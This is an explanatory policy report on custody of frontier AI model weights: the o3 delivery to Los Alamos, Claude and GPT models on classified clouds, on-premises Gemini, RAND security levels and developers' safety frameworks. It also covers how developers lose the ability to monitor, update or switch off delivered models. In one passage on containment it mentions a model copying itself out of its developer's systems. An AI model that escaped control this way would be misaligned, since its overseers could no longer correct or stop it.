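# Whether delivering frontier model weights to governments erodes the norm against giving them to customers

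## What model weights are and who can hold a copy

Companies that build the strongest closed AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, normally sell access to a model and keep the model itself. In May 2025 OpenAI delivered a copy of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and several companies have since agreed to deploy models on classified US government networks. The question is whether such deliveries make it harder for developers to refuse similar requests from allied governments, national cloud operators and large companies.

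The model OpenAI delivered is essentially a file. A large language model is a very long list of numbers, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with input text. Training starts the numbers at roughly random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Engineers call the finished list the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, puts the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in the terabytes, which a handful of hard drives can hold. OpenAI's representative brought o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a press account that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong.

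Model weights cost far more to produce than to copy. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These prices are old, but the gap between them is why weights matter. Whoever obtains the file skips the data collection, the research and the months of computing, and pays only to run the model.

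Running a model takes more than its weights. RAND also lists the model's architecture (its design, which an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights) and enough computing power as requirements. In practice, it also takes serving software, which spreads the model across many chips, queues requests and sends back answers. A paying customer gets this software along with the model. Google's product for customers' own data centres, for example, now includes a gateway that routes requests, balances the load between chips and logs every call (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

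Getting the chips to run a model is harder for an amateur than for a state or a large company. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs o3, has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper superchips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), though researchers share the machine and o3 may not use all of it. Commercial installations can be far smaller. Google's on-premises product ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks, according to *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025).

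Model weights form a single digital object, so a developer can hand over a complete working model without handing over the ability to build the next one. That ability lies in what RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) calls algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads.

### The ladder of custody

In a hosted deployment, the customer sends requests to a model on machines that the developer or its cloud partner administers. In a delivery, the developer puts a copy of the weights on machines that the customer or its contractor administers. Any organisation that administers machines holding a copy is a custodian, because its administrators could in principle copy the file even if a contract forbids it.

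Both arrangements vary considerably. The table below lists six cases, from the developer's own data centre to publication on the open internet. The answers in it are defaults that follow from who runs the machines. A contract can add duties, and confidential computing can remove some of an administrator's power. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes confidential computing as cryptographic protection for data while a chip is using it.

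| Rung and example | Who can copy the file | Who can switch the model off | Who can update it | Who sees how it is used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machines: Gemini on Google's public cloud | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Commercial cloud partner's machines: OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | The developer and the cloud company | Either company | The developer, through the cloud company | The cloud company; the developer as far as their contract allows |
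| Classified cloud run by a contractor: GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | The contractor's cleared administrators | The contractor, or the government that hires it | The contractor, by controlled transfer | The government and the contractor's cleared staff |
| Machines the customer owns: o3 on Venado | The customer's administrators | The customer | The customer, with a new file from the developer | The customer; the developer only by agreement |
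| Devices in the field: a portable server in a rugged case | The device's administrators, and possibly anyone who captures it | Whoever has the device in hand | The customer, when it can reach the device | The people using it; the customer once it collects the logs |
| Published weights: Meta's Llama models | Anyone | Nobody | Anyone, for their own copy | Whoever runs each copy |

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. A developer can disable a model for its customers only where it, or a partner that follows its instructions, runs the machines. A customer with its own copy of the weights would instead have faced a legal demand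 and had to decide whether to obey it.

Government users can also lose access to a model. Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency that holds a copy of the weights is protected against a decision by the developer, but its own government can still order it to stop using the model.

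Being able to update a model and monitor its use matters because some of its protection against misuse lies outside the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measures built into the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, from measures around it, such as monitoring and restricting access to vetted users. Fable 5 has both kinds. In the interview with Hendrix, the security researcher Alex Stamos said that Anthropic had retrained the model to refuse offensive hacking and had put a separate classifier in front of it, which inspects each prompt and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious.

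If Anthropic delivered Fable 5 to a customer, the trained refusals would come with the weights, but the custodian could weaken them by training the model further. The customer would have the classifier only if Anthropic supplied it as well, and it would work only as long as the custodian left it running. A developer can still have some view of how a delivered model is used, but only by agreement and for as long as the customer cooperates. In its statement on the national laboratories, for example, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations from its researchers with security clearances.

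The classified cloud is the hardest arrangement to sort into hosting or delivery. It is an isolated data-centre region that a commercial cloud company runs for government work at secret level or above. Microsoft put GPT-4 into one in May 2024, and a senior executive told Fortune (2024) that this was the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet. Pentagon officials still had to wait for the tool to be accredited before they could use it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). By January 2026 Microsoft was offering GPT-5.2 in both its Secret and Top Secret clouds (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026).

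In these deployments, Microsoft is both OpenAI's cloud partner and the government's contractor. One can fairly call the arrangement hosting, since Microsoft runs the machines and already serves OpenAI's models commercially, or delivery, since the machines sit inside the government's security perimeter and exist to serve the government. The label would matter if OpenAI and the government gave Microsoft conflicting instructions, for example about withdrawing a model. The contracts would then have to settle whose instructions Microsoft must follow.

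Microsoft's classified clouds are also air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside, so data and software come in only by a controlled transfer. The developer therefore cannot install a fix, read the logs or turn the model off from its own offices, and someone inside has to do it. An air gap also makes remote theft much harder, but it does not by itself stop an administrator already inside from making a second copy.

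A customer can house a copy of the weights without having much control over it, as Google's on-premises product shows. The connected version of Google Distributed Cloud runs in the customer's data centre while Google manages the software. Google's descriptions of the hardware differ. Sambi writes of the customer's "own hardware", whereas the product page, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, describes dedicated hardware that Google manages on the customer's site. If Google administers the system, the customer has little power over the copy on its premises, and the arrangement is closer to hosting than its location suggests.

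The air-gapped version gives the customer more control. Google supplies the hardware, but the customer can host, control and manage everything on its own premises with no connection to Google's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. "The customer" may be several parties. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* separates an infrastructure operator from the people who administer the platform and those who run applications on it, and Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* treats the operator as a party distinct from Google whose duties depend partly on the contract. The infrastructure operator is the most likely custodian in the sense used here. A user who can only send prompts to the model is not a custodian, even if that user's employer paid for the installation.

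Google sells an air-gapped appliance for field uses such as disaster response and defence, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment to date*. It weighs about 45 kg and fits in a rugged case. TechRadar mentions services such as data transfer and analytics, so the appliance shows that a portable air-gapped server exists, but not that anyone has put Gemini on it. If a frontier model were on such a machine, an opponent could carry the whole thing away, a risk that a guarded data centre mostly avoids.

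Publication gives the widest access to model weights, and it cannot be reversed. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once a developer has made a model public. A thief who posts a stolen file online has the same effect without the developer's consent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

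### What "on a classified network" leaves open

The fact that a model runs on a classified network indicates something about who may use it and what data it may handle, but not who holds the weights. Microsoft (2025) listed the same AI services across its ordinary government cloud and its Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Microsoft runs all three. Shirodkar reported that Google's air-gapped product is also authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions, but its operator may be the customer or a firm the customer hires. Venado is also on a classified network, and there the laboratory has the model on a government computer.

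Venado also shows that the network can change while the custodian stays the same. The machine spent its first year on open science, including materials and disease research. Los Alamos moved it to a classified network in 2025, before announcing that o3 was running there, and held the machine throughout. A company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy, so even the clearest example of a government holding its own copy involves a contractor. Venado still counts as a case of the customer holding the copy because Triad answers to the government and not to OpenAI.

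An air-gapped system is not necessarily classified. Google markets its air-gapped version to both governments and businesses with strict rules about where their data may go. The useful facts about any deal are who administers the machines, whose instructions that administrator must follow, and whether the developer can still see or stop what happens on them.

### Security levels

RAND's scale of five security levels describes how hard a copy of the weights is to steal, whoever holds it. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. At SL2 it can likely stop most opportunistic professionals, who make a moderate effort or do not single out their target, and at SL3 it can likely also stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the top states can mount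 more than a hundred times a year. SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and RAND says only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most of them. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. A classified site does not automatically reach SL5, because protection equivalent to the US standard for its most closely held Top Secret material is only one of the requirements, alongside others such as eight independent security layers. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out a first revision of what an AI data centre would have to do to qualify.

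## Whether a norm against handing over weights exists

Whether delivering weights to governments erodes a norm depends on what kind of norm exists, and people use the word "norm" in at least three senses.

The weakest form of the norm is a commercial habit. Hosting a model lets a developer charge by the token, update the model at will and keep the weights from rivals, so most developers of closed models would host even if nobody thought delivering weights was wrong. Price lists and product pages are enough to show such a habit. It can change as soon as enough customers will pay for something else, without anyone making an exception.

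A security commitment is a company's published promise to keep weights under particular controls. The promise must be specific enough for an outsider to tell when the company has broken it, so a general promise to take security seriously would not count.

For a norm to exist, developers must expect one another to keep their weights, and somebody must object when one of them doesn't. The best evidence would be a developer turning down a profitable sale and citing the norm as its reason. Weaker evidence would be a company that felt obliged to justify handing over weights, or rivals and researchers calling it a breach. Uniform behaviour proves little, because companies with the same incentives will often do the same thing without any rule.

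Delivering weights to a government can break a commitment or weaken a shared rule. If developers withhold weights only out of habit, it is harder to see how a delivery would weaken that habit, except by showing other customers that delivery is possible and prompting them to ask.

### Four versions of the rule

Someone who claims that frontier developers don't hand over weights could have any of four rules in mind:

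1. The developer-only rule: weights never leave the developer's own machines.
2. The trusted-host rule: weights never leave machines run by the developer or by a cloud company under contract to it.
3. The no-readable-copy rule: no customer administers machines that hold readable weights.
4. The off-switch rule: no customer can keep running a copy against the developer's will.

Weights are readable, in this sense, if an administrator can extract them in a form that another machine could run. An encrypted file is not readable to someone who lacks the key.

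The off-switch rule is stricter than the no-readable-copy rule. Anyone who can read the weights and has enough chips can keep running them, so a developer that wants a reliable off switch must also keep the weights unreadable. But keeping them unreadable doesn't guarantee an off switch, because a sealed machine with no network link could go on answering requests for years, even though its owner could never extract the weights.

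### Cloud hosting

Ordinary cloud hosting already breaks the developer-only rule. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon sells Anthropic's through Bedrock, its managed service for AI models. OpenAI may have gone further since. *OpenAI Models on Google Cloud* (Ganglani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 models were arriving on Google's cloud. The source is a personal blog, and Google could offer the models without holding their weights by forwarding each request to OpenAI. If Google does hold the weights, OpenAI has entrusted them to a company that builds a competing model.

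The trusted-host rule allows all of this. Microsoft holds OpenAI's weights as a custodian, but it earns money by serving the models and has a contract to protect. A customer that holds a copy for its own use has less to lose commercially if the weights leak.

### Gemini in customers' data centres

Google's on-premises product is the clearest commercial test of the trusted-host rule. On 9 April 2025, Shirodkar announced that Gemini would run in customers' own data centres, with a public preview in the third quarter. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that organisations could run on their own premises. Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar for their latest models at the time.

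SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google made Gemini generally available in air-gapped form on 27 August 2025 and announced a preview of the connected version the same day. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) date that preview to 3 September. Some customers may have had the air-gapped version earlier, because Shirodkar was already describing Gemini as available in that form in April.

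The Los Alamos delivery came about a month after Google's announcement, so it cannot have prompted Google's decision to sell Gemini this way, although OpenAI had announced its work with the national laboratories in January and Google may have known what was coming. Google was also serving companies. The early adopters named in SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* include three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the firm Liquid C2. In April 2026, Sambi quoted the chief executive of Samsung SDS on using on-premises Gemini to predict when factory equipment would need maintenance.

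Customers of the connected version have a copy of Gemini on a server they own, but Google has designed the system so that they cannot read it. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for buying, installing and maintaining that server. Google Cloud sets out how the pieces fit together:

- The customer orders one server in an exact configuration that Google has certified, a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and gives Google its identification details.
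- A Google technician visits to install the software.
- Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, sealed compartments designed to keep the server's administrators from reading what is in them.
- Through remote attestation, in which the server supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, Google checks that nobody has tampered with the compartments.
- If the link that carries these checks fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the compartments shut down until it returns.

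Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* advertises this as protection for both the model weights and the customer's prompts. The customer can unplug the server but should not be able to copy the model, and Google could presumably end the service by refusing to attest the machine. So the connected version complies with the no-readable-copy rule and the off-switch rule if the sealing works. That is not guaranteed, because the owner of a server has much more time and physical access than a remote attacker. The trusted-host rule fits less well, because Google runs the software but the customer runs the machine it is installed on.

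The air-gapped version is harder to judge. It needs no link to Google, so it cannot depend on the 30-minute check, although Google could build in a key that expires. If the customer or its contractor operates the system, that breaks the trusted-host rule and probably the off-switch rule too.

The evidence on whether the air-gapped operator can read the weights comes from companies that sell the equipment. NVIDIA advertises that its confidential computing protects sensitive code in on-premises Gemini models from unauthorised access. Cirrascale, which offers Gemini on this platform, claimed in an article reposted on longform.social that the model sits only in memory, never on a hard drive, and that any intrusion makes the machine turn itself off and lose the model. If so, a customer with no network link would need a way to reload the model after a shutdown, such as an encrypted copy kept on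 site or a new transfer from Google. With a copy on site, the security of the weights would also depend on that copy and on who holds its key.

Google may also be limiting which models it sends. TechTarget expected Gemini 2.5 Pro on customers' premises, but the only model that Google Cloud lists for the connected version is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line. Sambi announced newer Flash models for connected customers in April 2026. The following month, NVIDIA referred only to "Gemini 3.0" on Dell servers, while Dell (2026) specified Gemini 3 Flash. One possible reason is that a connected deployment consists of a single server, and a larger model might not run well on it. But a developer could also decide to put its second-best model on customers' machines and keep its best on its own, and none of the four rules would capture that choice.

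### Other companies' on-premises sales

Other developers have followed Google, though vendors' announcements make the trend look further along than it is. In May 2026, a Dell executive said that frontier models coming to Dell's servers had "so far only been available in the cloud", according to Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*. Google had already been selling air-gapped Gemini for almost nine months, but the remark suggests that Dell still expected its customers to be used to cloud-only access.

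ServeTheHome reported from the same event that OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google and others would make their frontier models available on-premises, and wondered where Anthropic was. It seems to have misread OpenAI's part. Dell announced that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would connect to the platform where businesses store their data, but an agent can read files in a customer's building while its model runs elsewhere. Dell did describe SpaceXAI's Grok models as deployable "fully on-premises". NVIDIA added that confidential computing would protect the weights, so Grok, like Gemini, may reach customers in a form they cannot read.

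Amazon is now also making Anthropic's and OpenAI's models available inside customers' data centres through a product called AI Factories, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Customers will access the models through Bedrock, which suggests that Amazon will keep running the machines. If it does, the trusted-host rule permits the arrangement, because the rule concerns who runs a machine, not whose building it is in. The custody terms would settle whether Amazon keeps that role, but a short trade report is weak evidence of what those terms are. Still, within 20 months both companies appear to have gone from offering no on-premises version of their latest models to offering one through a partner.

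Mistral and Cohere, two smaller developers, have made on-premises deployment a regular part of their business. Dell sells Mistral's platform for use on customers' own infrastructure, and Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* describes it running on full racks of Dell servers. Dell also offers Cohere's North, a platform for AI agents, for on-premises use. These sales break the trusted-host rule wherever the customer runs the servers. They don't establish that the customer can read the weights, because a company can sell on-premises deployment without making the weights readable, as Google's product shows.

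The evidence for Mistral is better. One of the leaks that RAND cites is of a Mistral model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and attributed it to an employee of an early-access customer. The employee could only leak a file that he or she could read, so Mistral had given at least one customer a readable copy of the model more than a year before OpenAI delivered o3.

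Some developers publish the weights of certain models and keep others closed. Google sells access to Gemini but publishes the weights of a separate family, Gemma, and NVIDIA lists both Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 4 among the open models that companies can run on Dell's hardware. Publication breaks all four rules for those models. It is weak evidence about the closed ones, because a developer publishes a model after deciding that it can accept losing control of it. It does show that these developers decide model by model and have no general objection to other people holding their weights.

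The table applies the four rules to the main cases.

| Practice | Developer-only | Trusted-host | No-readable-copy | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | Breaks | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Gemini, connected | Breaks | Partly fits | Fits if the sealing works | Fits if the sealing works |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Breaks | Breaks if the customer or its contractor operates it | Fits if the sealing works | Probably breaks |
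| Anthropic and OpenAI models in Amazon's AI Factories | Breaks | Fits if Amazon runs the machines | Probably fits | Probably fits |
| Mistral's early-access copy | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Published models such as Gemma 4 | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

The rule against giving customers a readable copy of the weights is the best-supported version of the norm, but only in a narrow form. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to follow it with commercial customers for their closed models, and it does not cover Mistral or published weights. Los Alamos is the obvious exception, unless an undisclosed protection stops the laboratory's administrators from reading o3's weights.

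Developers are already willing to put a model in a customer's building, so a bank that asks for that does not need the government delivery to Los Alamos as a precedent. It would matter as a precedent if the bank wanted a copy it could read, alter or keep running after its contract ended.

### What developers have promised

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

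The reasons for the low scores matter more here than the scores themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Some had weakened commitments between versions without clear justification. The study covers the frameworks as they stood in 2025 and assesses what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Even so, language this loose could hardly settle whether a particular delivery of weights was allowed.

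Safety frameworks usually treat weights as a matter of containment, meaning information security that prevents theft or stops a model from copying itself out. A containment commitment concerns how hard the weights should be to steal and need not specify who may hold them. If a developer applied its standard to every copy, it could still deliver one to any customer whose site met the standard. The framework would then limit which customers could receive weights without banning delivery altogether. A nuclear weapons laboratory might meet the standard where an ordinary company data centre would not.

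No developer appears to have promised in writing never to deliver its weights. OpenAI would now have to make an exception for Los Alamos, and Google would need one for every on-premises customer. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. An explicit promise about who holds the weights would be unusually easy to enforce, so companies would be less willing to make it even though it would be more valuable to outsiders.

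The closest thing to a written rule is advice from outside the developers. In a 2024 report, RAND recommended that developers centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls, and authorise fewer people to access them. Part of the reasoning is that few uses of a model require anyone to read all the weights, so a developer can keep them behind a narrow interface that resists copying and still give users the model's answers.

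RAND addressed this advice to developers as a way to improve their own security. Read literally, it counts against deliveries, because each one adds a system and a set of administrators, but a limited number of systems could include a customer's system. The advice was also not an industry pledge. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and warned that not every expert supported every recommendation.

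Developers have since followed only some of this advice. On-premises Gemini has the narrow interface, and its sealed compartments reduce what an administrator can see. But every connected deployment puts a copy of the weights on another server, so the number of places to attack grows with sales. Outside bodies have continued to work on standards, including the SL5 standard of 2026, but compliance is not assured. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) described the companies' security commitments as voluntary and their approaches as inconsistent.

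Mitch and colleagues outlined three ways to enforce common standards: legislation, certification by an industry body, or a requirement that developers meet security conditions before federal agencies use their models. Any of these could include a custody rule that developers have not written for themselves. The federal requirement would be odd because the government would set the terms for protecting the weights while also being the customer best placed to demand a copy.

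### What the silence over Los Alamos shows

If developers and researchers shared a rule against handing over weights, some of them should have complained when OpenAI delivered weights to Los Alamos. No prominent criticism on those grounds seems to have followed. This is only weak evidence against a shared rule, because the silence has several other possible explanations.

People may have accepted the rule but thought it didn't apply to a laboratory that had guarded nuclear secrets for eighty years. Those who disliked the deal may have cared more about an AI company working with a nuclear weapons laboratory than about where the weights were stored. Rival developers had the expertise to object, but they also had reason to want government business. And some people may not have noticed that the laboratory was getting the weights themselves, since announcements about government AI often don't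 make clear whether the government is getting a copy of a model or only access to one. None of these explanations implies that no one would object if a bank received a readable copy.

The reception of on-premises Gemini is better evidence, because no national-security exception covers a Japanese telecoms company. SiliconANGLE presented the launch as Google solving a longstanding problem for regulated industries. Trade publications are written for buyers, so security criticism would be unlikely to start there. Still, Google was selling something that the trusted-host rule forbids, and it promoted this as a benefit rather than defending it as an exception.

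The sellers took care to explain that customers would not be able to read the model. NVIDIA promised deployment "without exposing model IP or data". Cirrascale's representative gave a commercial reason in the article on longform.social, saying that the model is what matters most to Google, so it has to arrive in a form that nobody can steal. A company would protect an expensive asset this way whether or not it thought a norm required it. Commercial interest and a norm would lead to different decisions only if a valuable customer insisted on a copy it could read.

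## What governments have received so far

The US government is one customer with enough influence to insist on a readable copy of the weights. It has had o3 at Los Alamos since 2025, and it uses other closed models on classified networks. Companies and officials have been much more open about which models the government uses than about who administers the machines, so we often have to infer who holds a copy.

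### o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI on 30 January 2025. OpenAI would install models from its o-series, which reason through a problem before answering, on the Venado supercomputer. The laboratory would move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment, but did not explain Microsoft's role.

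The weights arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The briefcase account comes only from Vox, whose reporter visited Los Alamos in January 2026, eight months after the delivery, and did not name the person who described it to him.

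There is stronger evidence for the delivery itself. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the three laboratories, announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado's own chips. A machine needs a model's weights to run it, so the laboratory must have had a copy by then.

Venado may not have been on a classified network when the weights arrived. Vox reports that it moved to one in August, about three months after the delivery. Los Alamos National Laboratory said on 28 August only that the machine had moved "earlier this year", so the move may have happened before August. If Vox is right, one of OpenAI's best models spent the early summer on a machine that scientists were still using for open research. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no link to the wider internet, but it is unclear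 whether that was true of Venado before the move. If Venado did have such a link, the weights would have been easier to steal before the move than after it.

Scientists at all three laboratories now use o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The weights were probably delivered only once, because Livermore and Sandia share Venado and their staff can send requests to the model hosted at Los Alamos without having their own copy.

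The laboratory almost certainly administers Venado. It decided to move the machine to the classified network even though this cut off several research projects, and only the organisation in charge of a computer can make that kind of decision. It is less clear who administers the software that serves the model. It could be laboratory staff, OpenAI's researchers with security clearances, or Microsoft, whose unexplained role might have been to adapt the software for Venado. Whoever it is, the people who control the machine can normally read what is stored on it.

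The laboratory's administrators could not copy o3 if OpenAI had sealed the model, as Google does with the connected version of Gemini. Anthropic has published a white paper on designing such systems, though nothing links it to Los Alamos. OpenAI, the laboratory, NNSA and Vox do not mention encryption in their accounts of the delivery. Locked cases protect a file only in transit, so it needs separate protection once it is loaded onto a computer. Without evidence of sealing, the best guess is that the administrators could copy o3. That guess could easily be wrong, because a nuclear weapons laboratory would have good reasons not to publish its security arrangements.

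These accounts show no sign of an update either. In May 2026, a year after the delivery, OpenAI was still using o3 as its example of what Venado could run, and it called o3 a "then-frontier" model. OpenAI may have sent a newer model without announcing it. If it hasn't, the copy at Los Alamos is getting less valuable to a thief and less useful to the lab's scientists.

The terms for ending the arrangement are also unknown. OpenAI cannot take back a file, but it could ask the laboratory to delete every copy and let someone with clearance check. That check would have to cover any backups, as well as the drives that came in the briefcases if OpenAI's representative left them at the laboratory.

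### Copies inside classified clouds

The government also uses closed models on classified networks outside Los Alamos. Users on these networks cannot send prompts to a developer's public servers, so any model they use must run inside the network, with a copy of its weights there. This is true even where nobody has mentioned weights. Who administers the copy remains an open question.

Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service of May 2024 appears to be the earliest case. It put a copy of OpenAI's weights in a region built for the US government a year before the delivery to Los Alamos. Microsoft ran that region and already held OpenAI's weights for its commercial cloud, so no new company received them.

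Claude, Anthropic's model, reached classified systems through two other companies. In November 2024, Palantir, a software contractor to US military and intelligence agencies, announced that government customers could use Claude in a Palantir environment accredited at Impact Level 6. According to the news site OODA Loop, the Pentagon uses that level for systems with data classified up to secret, one step below top secret. Amazon's cloud supported the environment, and Claude ran through SageMaker, an Amazon service for building and running machine-learning systems. Anthropic has since built Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security customers that also runs on Amazon's infrastructure.

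The weights are therefore stored on machines that Amazon, Palantir or both administer. If Amazon runs the hardware, it has the deeper access. Palantir's staff may be able to open the weights file, which would make Palantir a second custodian of Claude there, or they may only be able to send requests to the model.

Anthropic claims to have been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and the first to deploy its models at the national laboratories. Microsoft's GPT-4 service came about six months before Palantir's announcement, so the claim about classified networks holds only if that service is excluded. Anthropic might not count a model that a cloud partner deployed, or a service that was still waiting for accreditation. The claim about the laboratories is compatible with OpenAI's delivery if "deploy" includes hosted access. Anthropic described its arrangement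 with Lawrence Livermore, which covers more than 10,000 staff, as an expansion of "access". Companies use the same language for hosted access and for delivering weights on physical drives, so their announcements are a poor guide to who holds the weights.

The best public evidence on who controls the classified copies of Claude comes from Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon, which followed a dispute over limits on military use. Ramasamy, an Anthropic representative, wrote in a court filing that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable a model. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) also reports that he said Anthropic can supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, and cannot see what military users type. In April 2026 the company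 told an appeals court that once the military has deployed Claude, it no longer has access to the model (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026) or visibility (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down its control over how the military used Claude, because the government was arguing that it had such control. But the claim about remote access is plausible for a classified network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said something similar outside court. When Bloomberg asked him whether the military had used the company's tools in a US airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

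If Anthropic's description is accurate, Claude is a classified-cloud deployment but close to a delivery, because Anthropic cannot switch the model off, update it unilaterally or monitor its use. The main reason for hesitating to call it a delivery is that Amazon also sells Claude to businesses and so has a commercial reason to protect the weights, whereas Los Alamos has no such reason to protect o3's.

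### The Pentagon agreements of 2026

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. The German broadcaster DW first reported agreements with seven companies, and the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists those seven and Oracle. The department did not define Impact Level 7, which presumably covers more sensitive data than level 6.

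The Department described all eight as frontier AI companies. It did not say what each would supply, but their usual businesses give a fair idea:

- OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop closed models. SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of Grok.
- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run clouds, where they can host other companies' models.
- NVIDIA mainly designs chips, though it also publishes models of its own.
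- Reflection is a start-up that makes open-source AI, according to DW.

The Pentagon can get a model whose weights are public without a special arrangement, so if Reflection or NVIDIA supplies one, the deal doesn't show whether developers will hand over closed models. In three of the other agreements, the developer is likely supplying its own closed model. Microsoft and Amazon also develop closed models and could be supplying those too.

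The Department said all eight companies would "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on both kinds of network. It did not mention weights, copies or who would run the machines. Three of the eight are large cloud companies, so the models will probably run more often in contractors' classified clouds than on Pentagon-owned computers. Google could also supply its air-gapped product. If the Pentagon operated that system itself, it would be a custodian of Gemini, though perhaps of a sealed copy.

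### The published contract records

Some of these questions should be answerable from contracts. In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of records it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The records cover contracts worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, and later amendments. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

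The July 2025 contracts were for prototypes and expertise. The companies agreed to provide access to their best language models, brief officials on how the models perform, forecast the risks of future models and take part in tabletop exercises. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on military missions. None of this requires the government to hold weights. However, "access" is The Intercept's word, and journalists may use it loosely, as companies do with "deploy".

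The Intercept reports no terms on holding, copying or returning weights, but there may be some in redacted passages or unreleased contracts. The government redacted its descriptions of items that it later added to the contracts, and all of a section headed "System Oversight" in an OpenAI amendment of 27 February 2026. The Intercept has received only OpenAI's contract for classified networks. It found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents, but those companies' classified contracts, which are not yet public, may have one.

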